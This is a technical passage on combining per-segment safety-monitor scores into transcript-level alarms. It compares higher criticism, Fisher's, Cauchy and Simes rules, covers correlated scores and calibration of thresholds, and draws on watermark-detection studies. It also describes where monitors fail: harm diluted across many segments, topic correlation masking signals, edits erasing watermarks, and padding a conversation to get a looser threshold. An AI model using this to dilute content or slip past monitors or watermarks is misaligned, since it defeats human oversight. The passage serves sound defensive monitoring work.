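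When harmful scores centre on a shift μ and r is below 1/4, the most informative cut-off for counting high scores is 2μ in the limit. Few segments of either kind score that high, but a harmful segment is far more likely to do so than a harmless one. At realistic sizes the best cut-off is closer to μ. For a shift of 1.5, the standardised excess is largest at a cut-off of about 2.35.

### What the boundary means for 1,000 segments

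With n = 1,000, √(2 log n) is 3.72, and the boundaries translate into the following shifts.

| Harmful segments | b | Smallest detectable shift, best rule | Smallest detectable shift, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.72 | 3.72 |

The gap between the two is a tenth of a standard deviation for twelve segments and zero for six or fewer. It becomes large only near 32 segments, where the mean also starts to be useful. The 150 faint segments are too many for the model to cover.

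The shifts in the table are also far too optimistic for a transcript this short, because they apply in a limit that 1,000 segments do not approach. The zero in the first row is plainly not achievable. To have an even chance of detecting twelve segments at a 1% false-alarm rate, a test based on the highest score requires a shift of about 2.7, not 1.49. A test that counts scores above 3.15 and raises an alarm when there are at least four requires a shift of about 2.4. Looking beyond the highest score therefore gains about a quarter of a standard deviation in practice. That is worth having if it takes no extra effort, but improving the monitor itself could easily gain more.

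Donoho and Jin acknowledged that the theory becomes accurate only slowly as the number of scores grows. Their simulation used a million scores, of which 1,000 had a shift of about 2. They also calculated the standardised excess for still weaker signals and compared it with the value that higher criticism typically reaches by chance. In one example, √n of the scores were harmful and r was 0.05, which is detectable according to the theorem. Yet the expected excess was below the chance level both with a million scores (1.64 against 2.29) and with ten billion (2.29 against 2.50). Few transcripts contain even a million segments.

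### Watermarks that survive editing

The closest tests on language-model text come from watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in a model's choice of tokens so that someone with a secret key can later recognise the text. Human editing destroys the mark at some tokens, so an edited text is a mixture of tokens with and without a signal, as in the rare-and-weak model. Each segment here is a single token, and an alarm means that the text came from the watermarked model.

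*Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) studies the Gumbel-max watermark, which OpenAI has implemented internally. At each position, the watermark key and the preceding few tokens determine a random-looking number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the token with the highest log(U)/P, where P is the token's ordinary probability. Overall, each token is still chosen with probability P, but the chosen tokens tend to have a high U.

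A verifier with the key recomputes U for every token in a text. If a person wrote or edited the token, or edited the tokens just before it, U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so 1 − U is an exact p-value. A surviving watermarked token tends to have a small p-value. The signal is weak when the model was almost certain of the next token, because it would have picked that token regardless of U.

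Existing detectors add up per-token scores, and they catch far fewer texts after edits. In 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, a standard detector caught 87.8% of unedited texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught 64.7% after 5% of the tokens were replaced with synonyms, and 30.2% when the replaced tokens were the 5% that carried the strongest signal.

Tr-GoF, the detector Li and colleagues propose, belongs to the same family as higher criticism. At every cut-off, it compares the share of p-values at or below the cut-off with the share expected in human text, measures the gap with a divergence, and takes the largest gap. A setting s selects the divergence. With s = 2 the rule is higher criticism, and with s = 1 it uses the same divergence as Berk–Jones. Tr-GoF leaves out the most extreme cut-offs for the reason given earlier. Li and colleagues set its threshold by simulation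 because the theoretical one is inaccurate at realistic lengths.

Their theory compares Tr-GoF with rules that add up token scores. Let the share of tokens with a surviving watermark be n^(−b), and let the model's uncertainty, meaning the probability it gives to everything except its top choice, be n^(−q). In the limit:

- Tr-GoF and the likelihood ratio detect the watermark if q + 2b < 1, and above that line no rule does.
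- Sum-based rules need q + b < 1/2.

Ignoring constants, with 10,000 tokens and q = 0.2, Tr-GoF would need the watermark to survive at about 2.5% of tokens, and a sum-based rule would need about 6.3%. If b is above 1/2, detection is impossible however uncertain the language model was, because a fixed vocabulary limits how much evidence a single token can carry. In the normal model, by contrast, one sufficiently extreme segment is enough for detection.

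In experiments, Tr-GoF had a smaller advantage, and only in some conditions. Li and colleagues generated 400-token continuations of 1,000 news-like documents. At a temperature of 0.1, which makes the model's choices nearly predictable, the sum-based detectors missed about 60% of unedited watermarked texts, and the best version of Tr-GoF missed about 30%. At a temperature of 0.5, most methods missed only 1% after 100 tokens. With random edits at a temperature of 0.7, the best sum-based detector beat Tr-GoF by an average of two percentage points.

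They also measured how much of a text someone could edit before detection failed, averaging over 100 well-known poems that OPT-1.3B either recited or imitated. The best sum-based detector adds up −log p over all tokens, which is Fisher's rule.

| Task and type of edit | Higher criticism (s = 2) | Fisher's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting, substitution | 39.5% | 38.0% |
| Reciting, insertion | 45.6% | 44.1% |
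| Reciting, deletion | 42.7% | 41.9% |
| Imitating, substitution | 38.9% | 38.6% |
| Imitating, insertion | 43.1% | 41.7% |
| Imitating, deletion | 42.4% | 41.0% |

Higher criticism performs best in every row, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. The surviving signal is rarer than the edit percentages suggest. Each token's U depends on the five tokens before it, so a single edit can erase the signal at up to six positions. If an editor replaces 40% of the tokens at random, about 5% of positions (0.6^6) keep their signal. Fisher's rule is only slightly behind even when the signal is that sparse.

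In *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a different watermark, for which higher criticism again has the better theoretical boundary, and compared it with a plain sum in simulations of 100 to 100,000 tokens. On the line where the sum should begin to fail in theory, the sum detected about 30% of texts at every length, while higher criticism approached 100% as texts grew. With fewer tokens, however, the sum often did better, and they concluded that it was the more robust choice in practice for short texts. A transcript of 1,000 turns or agent steps is short by this standard if a monitor scores each turn or step, but it may not be if the monitor scores each token.

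### How much and where

Two papers from 2026 extend this work to questions that also arise after a monitor raises an alarm. The first, *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026), addresses how many items in a collection are positive. It estimates the share of documents that came from a watermarked model when users may have edited each one by a different, unknown amount. Without assumptions about the editing, the share could be as high as 100%, because a heavily edited document looks exactly like a human one. With assumptions about how much of the watermark survives, the method gives a range, which was about 14% to 38% for a true share of 20%.

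Ye also corrects the usual model of edited text. If someone replaces a token and leaves the preceding ones alone, the verifier recomputes the same numbers U that the model used. The model chose the original token over the replacement using those numbers, so the replacement tends to have a lower U than a token in human text. Such edits therefore remove the original token's evidence and also contribute negative evidence. This weakens a pooling rule that adds up evidence over all segments but barely affects one that only counts small p-values.

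In Ye's simulations, one well-chosen cut-off generally gave a range as narrow as twelve cut-offs did. Choosing that cut-off relied on a model of how the watermark weakens, and a developer looking for an unknown kind of harm has no comparable model. The result still supports the earlier observation that a roughly suitable cut-off captures most of the benefit of scanning.

The second question is which tokens still carry the watermark. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (Blanchet, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even one such token, with a vanishing share of false finds, is strictly harder than detecting that the text contains some. The theory allows the vocabulary size to grow with the text length n, as n^a. A larger vocabulary helps because the model can pick a very improbable token only if that token's U is extremely close to 1, so such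 a pick is strong evidence by itself.

With 10,000 tokens, q = 0.2 and a = 0.5, again ignoring constants, detection is possible if the watermark survives at more than about 0.25% of tokens, but locating any watermarked token requires more than 1%. Between those two shares, a verifier can know that the text is partly machine-written but cannot identify any machine-written token. With a fixed vocabulary, locating them is never possible in this limit. These results cover rules that judge each token by its own score, and a rule that looked for runs of neighbouring tokens could do better. Blanchet and colleagues also prove that, in their wider model, Tr-GoF still detects the watermark wherever detection is possible.

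### Rare faults in running a model

Counting high scores also helped in a test unrelated to watermarks. Companies that run open models for customers may use a cheaper version than they advertise or have bugs in their software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks for this by recomputing each token with a trusted copy of the model and the same random seed. A token scores zero if it matches the trusted copy's choice. Otherwise, its score is how much higher the trusted copy rated its own choice. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match, and the rest differ because of harmless rounding errors that vary between types of hardware.

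The researchers simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the model's probabilities and picked one of its two most likely tokens at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with larger rounding differences than the others they tested, averaging the token scores over as many as 10,000 tokens failed to separate the faulty provider from honest ones. They then set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero, capped the most extreme scores, and averaged again. With the same scores from 10,000 tokens, this method separated them perfectly at a false-positive rate of 1%.

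In a batch of 10,000 honest tokens, about one exceeds the 99.99th percentile by chance. Similarly, about one segment in an honest transcript of 1,000 exceeds the cut-off of 3.09. Because the cap limits how much any one token can add, the pooled score is close to a count of the tokens above the 99.99th percentile.

A lower cap, at the 99.9th percentile, worked better for detecting a model run at lower numerical precision. That fault disturbs many tokens slightly, and the lower cap kept rare large scores from masking the small shifts. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several pooling rules side by side for different kinds of fault. They tested the tail-focused rule on only one model and one simulated bug, and they knew the bug was rare when they chose the cut-off.

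### Known and estimated null distributions

None of these experiments used scores from a safety monitor. The watermark results depend on the verifier knowing the null distribution exactly, which is possible because whoever designed the watermark also designed the random numbers. When Li and colleagues tested their detectors on 5,000 human-written texts with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, the measured rates were between 0.6% and 1.4%. A safety monitor's developer instead has to estimate the null distribution from benign transcripts, and future benign transcripts may differ from those.

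Higher criticism is more sensitive to such errors than the maximum. Suppose a developer believes that 5% of benign segments exceed some cut-off, but 6% do in this week's traffic. In a transcript of 1,000 segments, that adds 10 to an expected count of 50. The standard deviation is 6.9, so the standardised excess rises by 1.5, which is below the threshold of 4. In a transcript of 100,000 segments, the error adds 1,000, or 14.5 standard deviations, and almost every benign transcript raises an alarm. If the same 20% relative error affected the extreme scores that trigger the maximum, its false-alarm rate would rise only from 1% to 1.2%, whatever the transcript's length.

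Ye found the same pattern across documents. An error of 0.01 in the null distribution did no harm with 2,000 documents, but with 100,000 the calculated ranges contained the true share too rarely. Ye had scored 12,000 human documents with three keys and found no robust departure from the exact null distribution, although the largest deviation at the cut-offs used was about 0.01. Estimating the null distribution from a separate sample of human text solved the problem at 100,000 documents, but the sample had to be large to keep the ranges narrow.

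A small calibration set raises the false-alarm rate of higher criticism, as it does for Fisher's rule. With n transcript segments and m calibration segments, the variance of the excess is larger by a factor of 1 + n/m. If m equals n, an apparent excess of 4 standard deviations is actually 2.8. If m is ten times n, the excess is overstated by only about 5%.

Higher criticism can avoid the cut-offs where these errors distort it most. If it scans only p-values between 0.001 and 0.01, a 20% error in the benign rate adds at most 0.6 standard deviations to the statistic in a 1,000-segment transcript, but up to 6.3 in one of 100,000. Scanning this range is enough to detect the twelve moderate segments but misses most of the evidence from the 150 faint ones. The developer can also set the threshold from the pooled scores of whole benign transcripts rather than from theory. This restores the intended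 false-alarm rate for traffic like the calibration set but lowers detection, because the threshold must then allow for benign transcripts whose scores are all slightly high.

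## When segment scores are correlated

The false-alarm rates in the running example hold only if benign scores are independent, but real monitors' scores are correlated. This correlation has three common sources. Neighbouring segments share context, so one alarming word can raise several scores in a row. All the segments of a transcript share a topic and a style. And if a developer converts scores to p-values, every p-value depends on the same calibration set. In all three cases, high benign scores tend to occur together, so a rule that adds up scores counts the same coincidence many times.

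### Neighbouring segments

Suppose adjacent benign scores have a correlation of 0.5, scores two segments apart 0.25, scores three apart 0.125, and so on. Each score on its own is still standard normal. The sum of n independent scores would have a variance of n. Here every score also varies with the scores on both sides of it, which raises the variance of a long transcript's sum to about

n × (1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …)) = 3n.

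The average of 1,000 such scores varies as much as the average of 333 independent ones, so the effective sample size is 333. The scaled sum has a standard deviation of √3 ≈ 1.73 instead of 1, so it exceeds the usual threshold of 2.33 in 9% of benign transcripts rather than 1%.

Raising the threshold to 2.33 × 1.73 = 4.03 restores the 1% false-alarm rate, but the mean then detects the 150 faint segments only 45% of the time, down from 93%. Detection would return to 93% in a transcript three times as long with the same share of faint segments.

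### A shared topic

The effect of a topic does not fade with distance. A simple model gives each benign segment the score

s = √0.05 × V + √0.95 × ε,

where V is one standard normal number for the whole transcript and ε is a fresh one for each segment. Any two scores in a transcript then have a correlation of 0.05, however far apart they are. That sounds negligible, but 1,000 segments form almost half a million pairs, and every pair contributes. The variance of the scaled sum is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 51, and its standard deviation is 7.1. With the threshold at 2.33, 37% of benign transcripts raise an alarm.

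| Correlation between scores | Effective sample size | False alarms at 2.33 | Threshold for 1% | Detection of the 150 faint segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% | 2.33 | 93% |
| 0.5 between neighbours, then halving | 333 | 9% | 4.03 | 45% |
| 0.001 between all pairs | 500 | 5% | 3.29 | 64% |
| 0.01 between all pairs | 91 | 24% | 7.7 | 12% |
| 0.05 between all pairs | 20 | 37% | 16.6 | 4% |

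The effective sample size can never exceed 1/0.05 = 20, and the detection rate stays at about 4% however long the transcript is.

The 150 faint segments raise a transcript's average score by 0.12. The topic raises it by 0.22 × V, which is at least 0.12 in about 30% of benign transcripts. A transcript with diluted harm therefore has an average score like that of a benign transcript on a sensitive topic. For example, a social worker drafting a long series of letters about fraud against the elderly and a nephew slowly cutting his aunt off from her bank may both get slightly raised scores throughout.

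A better pooling rule would help little here, but ranking each segment against benign segments on the same topic could reduce the correlation. If the correlation fell from 0.05 to 0.001, the mean would detect 64% of these transcripts instead of 4%.

### The maximum under correlation

The threshold of 4.26 for the maximum is a Bonferroni limit, so it stays valid whatever the correlation. When high scores occur together, they fall in fewer transcripts, so fewer transcripts raise an alarm and the threshold is stricter than necessary.

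With a common correlation of 0.05, the maximum's false-alarm rate is 0.99%. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 0.5%, and if all 1,000 scores were identical it would be 0.001%. The maximum detects the strong segment 77% of the time in each case, because correlation does not change the distribution of that segment's score. A developer who worries that shared topics make scores correlated therefore has a reason to prefer the maximum, whether or not they believe harm is sparse.

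### A shared calibration set

Rank-based p-values are correlated even when the raw scores are not, because an unusual calibration set makes them all too small or all too large. Bates and colleagues calculated that when two benign segments are ranked against the same m calibration segments, applying any function, such as the logarithm, to both p-values gives two values with a correlation of exactly 1/(m + 2).

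With 1,000 calibration segments, the correlation is 0.001, as in the third row of the table. Over a transcript of n segments, these small correlations multiply the variance of Fisher's sum by about 1 + n/m, the same factor as for higher criticism, which is 2 here. The chi-squared threshold does not account for this extra variance, so Fisher's rule raises too many alarms. With three transcript segments for every calibration segment, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% on average, and one calibration set in ten gives a rate of 71.7% or more.

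The remedy is to stretch the distance between the threshold and the benign average of 2n:

corrected threshold = 2n + √(1 + n/m) × (usual threshold − 2n).

In the running example, the threshold is 2,000 + 1.41 × 150 = 2,212 instead of 2,150, which keeps the false-alarm rate at 1% on average over calibration sets. A developer who wants the rate to be no higher than 1% for 90% of calibration sets can use Bates and colleagues' formula, which gives a threshold of 2,233. At 2,212, Fisher's rule detects the 150 faint segments about 75% of the time, down from 97%. With 10,000 calibration segments, the threshold is 2,157 and almost all of this loss in detection disappears.

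Simes's test does not need this correction. The p-values are positively dependent in a way that lets the test control its false-alarm rate on average over calibration sets, just as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls its false discovery rate.

These results assume that the benign segments are independent apart from the calibration set they share. Segments from the same transcript violate this assumption, as do calibration segments cut from a few long transcripts. If ten benign transcripts supply 10,000 calibration scores, and scores from the same transcript have a correlation of 0.05, the average of those scores is only as precise as the average of 196 independent ones.

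### Correcting the variance

The statistician Morton Brown proposed a more general repair for Fisher's rule in 1975, and Kost and McDermott later refined it. The method keeps the sum but compares it with a rescaled chi-squared distribution, c × χ² with f degrees of freedom. The two constants give this distribution the same mean and variance as the sum has on benign transcripts:

c = variance / (2 × mean), f = 2 × mean² / variance.

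For independent segments, c is 1 and f is 2n, which gives the ordinary rule. With a common correlation of 0.05 in the running example, c is about 42 and f about 47, so the 1,000 segments behave like two dozen very noisy ones. The threshold rises from 2,150 to about 3,080. Without the correction, about a third of benign transcripts would raise an alarm. The correction fixes the false-alarm rate but doesn't recover the detection lost to correlation, and Fisher's rule then detects the 150 faint segments only about 4% of the time.

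A developer can estimate the variance from benign transcripts, but one variance may not describe all of them. Suppose that 90% of benign transcripts have no shared effect and the other 10%, perhaps those about computer security, have a correlation of 0.5. The average correlation is 0.05, so the corrected threshold for the mean is again 16.6. The false-alarm rate is 2.3% instead of 1%, and almost all the false alarms come from the security transcripts, 23% of which trigger an alarm.

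### Removing the correlation before pooling

A shared topic also causes false alarms in higher criticism. In a benign transcript of 1,000 segments, the expected number of scores above the benign median is 500, with a standard deviation of 15.8 if the scores are independent and 91 if they have a common correlation of 0.05. With that correlation, 24% of benign transcripts exceed 500 by more than 4 times the independent standard deviation. Four is roughly the alarm threshold for the version of higher criticism that ignores extreme p-values. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) warns that plain higher criticism can be unsatisfactory under strong correlation.

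A variant called generalized higher criticism keeps the scores unchanged and divides each excess by a standard deviation that accounts for the correlation. At the median, this standard deviation is nearly six times larger than it would be for independent scores. At a cut-off of 3.09, it rises only from 1.0 to 1.3, because extreme scores seldom coincide when the correlation is this weak. The correction therefore makes the 150 faint segments much harder to detect but has little effect on detecting the twelve moderate ones.

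Correlation can also make detection easier. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (Hall and Jin, 2009) shows that, when the correlation is known, sparse signals are hardest to detect in independent noise. If the noise is correlated, a detector can partly predict the noise in each score from neighbouring scores and subtract it.

When neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best prediction of a benign score is 0.4 times the sum of the scores on either side. Subtracting this prediction from each score reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.77. A single harmful segment keeps its whole shift because its neighbours are benign. The strong segment's shift therefore rises from 5 standard deviations to about 6.5 (5/0.77), and the maximum detects it 99% of the time instead of 77%.

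Innovated higher criticism applies the same idea to many weak signals. It transforms the scores to make the noise independent, which spreads each signal over a few positions. It then gathers each signal back into one position and scans the cut-offs as usual. In one of Hall and Jin's simulations, 32 of 1,000 scores carried a signal and immediate neighbours had a correlation of 0.4. With each method at its best threshold, the false-alarm and miss rates added up to 0.144 for standard higher criticism, 0.035 after making the noise independent, and 0.005 after also gathering the signals.

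The method depends on three conditions that monitor data often break:

- *Harmful segments are few and scattered at random.* If the twelve moderate segments are adjacent, each one's neighbours are shifted too, and the subtraction removes most of the signal. The shift in the middle of the run falls from 2.8 to about 0.7 standard deviations. The maximum detected such a run about half the time before the subtraction and detects it about 5% of the time afterwards. Harmful sentences scored token by token are runs of this kind. Hall and Jin extend the method to clusters, but a developer would have to know their shape.
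- *The correlation is known.* Hall and Jin suggest estimating it from a longer stretch of data than the one under test, which works if the noise behaves the same way throughout. Agent transcripts switch between conversation, code and program output, and the correlation may change at each switch. Li and colleagues dismiss detection methods based on stationary noise or temporal correlation for a related reason, that they do not apply to text generation.
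- *The correlation fades with distance.* A shared topic does not fade. The equivalent step there is to subtract the transcript's own average from every score. This slightly helps the maximum, which then detects the strong segment 81% of the time, but it also removes the average shift that revealed the 150 faint segments.

Diluted harm can still be partly detected after the average is subtracted. A topic raises every segment's score, whereas the harm raises only 150 of them and so widens the spread. A test of the spread would detect this transcript about a third of the time, which is better than 4%. But the test requires benign transcripts to have exactly the spread that the model assumes, and many harmless things, such as a change of subject halfway through, also widen it.

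### The Cauchy rule at a fixed false-alarm rate

One or two extreme p-values usually determine the Cauchy average. Normal scores that are not perfectly correlated rarely reach extreme values together, so correlation has little effect on the far tail of the average. Liu and Xie's guarantee for the rule depends on this. The guarantee is exact only as the permitted false-alarm rate goes to zero, so it is only approximate at the fixed rates developers use, such as 1% or 5%.

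Ota (2026), in *Fixed-Level Calibration of the Cauchy Combination Test*, worked out what happens at a fixed rate, using the same model of a single shared effect V as above. When the common correlation ρ is small, the pooled number on benign transcripts is approximately

a standard Cauchy variable + 0.60 × s × V, where s = √ρ × (log n)^1.5.

The second term comes from the topic, which makes large Cauchy scores slightly more or less common throughout the transcript. With 1,000 segments and ρ = 0.05, s is about 4.1 and the topic moves the pooled number by 2.4 × V. This shift hardly matters for a target false-alarm rate of 1%, where the threshold is 31.8. The formula gives a true rate of 1.01%, and raising the threshold to 32.0 corrects it. For a 5% target, the threshold is only 6.3, and the true rate is about 6.4%.

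The error grows with both length and correlation. In Ota's simulations at a nominal 5%, the false-alarm rate exceeded 15% for 20,000 p-values with a correlation of about 0.10. The corrected threshold kept it below about 7.5% at every setting. Ota also shows that the correction barely reduces detection when the uncorrected rule was already nearly accurate. The Cauchy rule therefore needs little adjustment for an alarm set at 1% or stricter, although it could not detect the 150 faint segments even before the correction.

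The correction requires ρ, which Ota estimates as one minus the variance of the z-scores within the set being tested. For a single transcript of 1,000 segments, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, nearly as large as the correlation, so it makes more sense to estimate ρ from many benign transcripts. The theory covers only one effect shared by all segments. Ota leaves open the case of several shared effects, or of separate blocks of segments that each have their own effect, which would describe an agent working through unrelated subtasks.

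### Rules that are valid under any dependence

Some rules need no assumption about correlation. Bonferroni's correction is the best known. In *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012), Vovk and Wang discuss others, including doubling the average p-value, which an old result shows gives a valid p-value.

The factor of 2 is needed to cover an unusual form of dependence. Suppose two p-values are equal except when they fall below 0.01, when one is u and the other is 0.01 − u. Each is still a valid p-value, but 1% of the time their average is exactly 0.005. An average of 0.005 therefore needs a p-value of at least 0.01, which is twice the average.

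This protection makes faint signals much harder to detect. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the average p-value in a transcript must be 0.005 or lower. The 150 faint segments reduce it only from 0.5 to 0.468. To reach 0.005, all 1,000 segments would need a shift of about 3.6. Fisher's rule is little better. Its version for arbitrary dependence multiplies the geometric mean of the p-values by e, which raises the threshold on Fisher's sum from 2,150 to about 11,200.

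*Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measures how much assuming nothing about dependence lowers the threshold for several merging rules. For each rule, it takes the threshold that is correct for independent p-values and the one that is correct for identical p-values, and divides each by the threshold that is safe under any dependence. The results below are for 400 p-values and a 1% false-alarm rate. A ratio of 9 means that a developer who assumes nothing must use a threshold one-ninth of the one that would be correct if the dependence were known.

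| Rule | Ratio if p-values are independent | Ratio if p-values are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value (Bonferroni) | 1.005 | 400 |
| Simes | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Cauchy | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Harmonic mean | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Geometric mean (Fisher) | 89 | 2.7 |

Bonferroni's correction loses almost no power when p-values are close to independent, and Fisher's rule loses the least when they are nearly identical. Simes's test and the Cauchy rule have the same ordinary threshold whether p-values are independent or identical, and Chen and colleagues prove that they are the only rules in two broad families with this property. In simulations with a shared effect, the unadjusted Simes test kept its false-alarm rate at 1% for every correlation, while the rate for Fisher's rule rose quickly as correlation increased.

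They also applied the rules to 3,170 p-values from a breast-cancer study, one for each gene, deleting the smallest remaining p-value until the combined result was no longer significant at 5%. With thresholds valid under any dependence, every rule lost significance after one or two deletions. With thresholds for independent p-values, Simes's test stayed significant through about 20 deletions, the Cauchy rule through 70, the harmonic mean through 110 and Fisher's rule through 400. Nobody can tell from a single set of p-values how much of that difference is real evidence and how much comes from a false assumption of independence. A monitor's developer is better placed than the geneticists to judge this, because benign transcripts are plentiful and show how segment scores vary together.

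Rules for arbitrary dependence are also stricter than necessary when the p-values are correlated only because they share a calibration set. Magnani and colleagues point out that the joint distribution of the ranks is then fully known, and that Simes's test beats any rule that ignores this distribution. The average p-value for a benign transcript also has a known distribution, the one used in the Mann–Whitney test, a standard comparison of two samples by rank. With 1,000 segments in both the transcript and the calibration set, the threshold for the average is 0.470, instead of 0.005 under arbitrary dependence, and the test detects the 150 faint segments about 55% of the time. This threshold is invalid if the transcript's segments share a topic, because their scores are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores.

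### Resampling blocks and whole transcripts

A developer can set the alarm threshold without modelling the correlation by building artificial benign transcripts from real ones and pooling their scores. The developer draws blocks of consecutive segments and joins them, because drawing segments one at a time would destroy the correlation. This works if the blocks are much longer than the range of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring segments and blocks of 20 segments, the resulting threshold on the mean score gives a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, close to the intended 1%.

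Building artificial transcripts from blocks of segments fails when the scores are correlated because the segments share a topic. If each artificial transcript mixes blocks from 50 different conversations, the effects of their topics largely cancel out, and the threshold comes out at 3.2 when it should be 16.6. With a common correlation of 0.05 between segment scores, about 32% of real benign transcripts would then raise an alarm.

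Drawing whole transcripts preserves both the correlation between neighbouring segments and the effect of their shared topic. If the developer ranks every transcript against the same fixed calibration set, the threshold also reflects that set's quirks. The method requires no formula for the correlation, because it sets the threshold directly on the pooled numbers of benign transcripts. It needs more data, however, since each transcript counts as one observation regardless of how many segments it has. The transcripts must also be independent. If one security team produces 500 of the 5,000 benign transcripts, all about the same malware, the developer should draw whole teams or users instead, which further reduces the number of independent observations.

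## Setting the threshold on benign transcripts

The most direct way to set an alarm threshold is to run the monitor on many benign transcripts, pool each one's scores into a single number, and choose a threshold that few of these numbers exceed. If 10 of 1,000 benign transcripts have pooled numbers above 4.3, a threshold of 4.3 gives a transcript false-alarm rate of about 1%. The pooled numbers already reflect any correlation between scores within a transcript, so the developer does not have to model it. In the earlier example with a common correlation of 0.05, this method would give roughly the right threshold for the mean, 16.6.

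If the monitor can raise an alarm partway through a transcript, the number to record for each benign transcript is the highest pooled score it reaches at any point.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that exactly 1% of the calibration transcripts exceed may have a true false-positive rate above 1%, because the highest scores in a random sample may happen to be low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets with about 500 benign examples each. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the benign examples exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-positive rate below 5%, and choosing thresholds by cross-validation did no better.

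Their remedy is to move the threshold up the sorted list until the risk of such a mistake is small. Let a be the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and d the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Sort the n pooled numbers from lowest to highest, and raise an alarm when a new transcript scores above the kth. The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Let q be the value that a benign transcript exceeds with probability a. The threshold is too low if the kth number is below q.
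2. That requires at least k of the n calibration numbers to be below q.
3. Each number is below q with probability 1 − a, independently of the others, so the count of such numbers follows a binomial distribution.
4. The chance that the threshold is too low is therefore at most

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) · (1 − a)^j · a^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The developer picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most d.

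The safest choice on the list is the highest number, k = n, for which v is (1 − a)^n. If even that exceeds d, the calibration set is too small, so the minimum size is

n ≥ log(d) / log(1 − a).

For a false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, this gives 299 benign transcripts. For 0.1% it gives 2,995.

With the minimum number of benign transcripts, the threshold has to be the highest benign score in the set, which is usually stricter than necessary. The table shows how much this lowers detection in the running example, with a = 1% and d = 5%. Detection rates are averages over possible calibration sets.

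| Benign transcripts | Number allowed above the threshold | Average true false-alarm rate | Maximum, one strong segment | Mean, 150 faint segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 64% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% | 71% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% | 76% | 92% |
| Null distribution known | – | 1% | 77% | 93% |

The guarantee does not depend on how the monitor computes its scores, as *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package that extends the method to several classes ordered by severity, also points out. A bad monitor still gets a valid threshold, but its detection rate is low. The calibration transcripts must be separate from the data used to train the monitor, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the minimum size applies only to this separate set.

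The proof assumes that the transcripts are independent and come from the same source as future benign traffic. Suppose 30 users each supply ten nearly identical transcripts. The 300 transcripts carry about as much information as 30, so the chance that the highest score among them is too low a threshold rises from 5% to about 74% (0.99^30).

It also assumes that every calibration transcript is benign. If 50 of 10,000 are harmful and all score high, they make up 50 of the 83 transcripts above the threshold. The other 33 are benign, so the true false-alarm rate is about 0.3% and the monitor misses more harm than it needs to. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by estimating how much the mislabelled items distort the error rate and choosing a lower threshold. The method's guarantee is approximate for small samples.

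### Calibrating on segments instead

When segments are independent, a Bonferroni threshold needs practically the same amount of benign data as the direct method. For transcripts of 1,000 segments, a Bonferroni threshold at the 1% level requires p-values of 0.00001. About 100,000 benign segments are enough to make a p-value that low possible, but 95% confidence in the threshold requires 299,572, according to the formula above with a = 0.00001. That is about 300 transcripts, compared with 299 for the direct method.

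The direct method's guarantee holds even when segments are correlated, as long as the transcripts are independent. The segment method's formula treats each segment as a separate observation, so its guarantee fails when segments are correlated. The segment method also tends to set a stricter threshold than necessary, and it only works when a transcript's score is the maximum of its segment scores.

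This method's advantage is that it can set a threshold for transcripts longer than any in the calibration set. A developer with 30,000 benign transcripts of ten segments each has 300,000 segments, enough to set a threshold for 1,000-segment transcripts. This works only if segments late in a long transcript score like segments in a short one.

### Transcript length

A threshold on the maximum segment score that suits short transcripts raises too many alarms on long ones. If the false-alarm rate is 1% for transcripts with 100 independent segments, it is 9.6% for those with 1,000 and 63% for those with 10,000. This may explain some of the false positives that Kramár and colleagues measured on very long inputs.

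The mean avoids this problem only if scores are independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.05, the right threshold for the scaled sum is 5.7 at 100 segments and 16.6 at 1,000.

Calibrating on a realistic mix of lengths corrects the overall false alarm rate but concentrates the false alarms in long transcripts. Suppose 90% of transcripts have 100 segments and 10% have 10,000. If a single threshold on the maximum segment score gives an overall rate of 1%, it flags about 0.1% of the short transcripts and 9% of the long ones. Interrupting a long session also wastes more work than interrupting a short one.

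Separate thresholds for each transcript length can give both groups a false-alarm rate of 1%. In this example, a single threshold of 4.27 detects one strong segment a little over three-quarters of the time at either length. With separate thresholds of 3.72 for short transcripts and 4.75 for long ones, detection rises to 90% for the short transcripts and falls to 60% for the long ones. An attacker who knows this could pad a conversation with harmless messages to qualify for the higher threshold, so a developer might accept a somewhat higher false-alarm rate on long transcripts to keep their threshold down.

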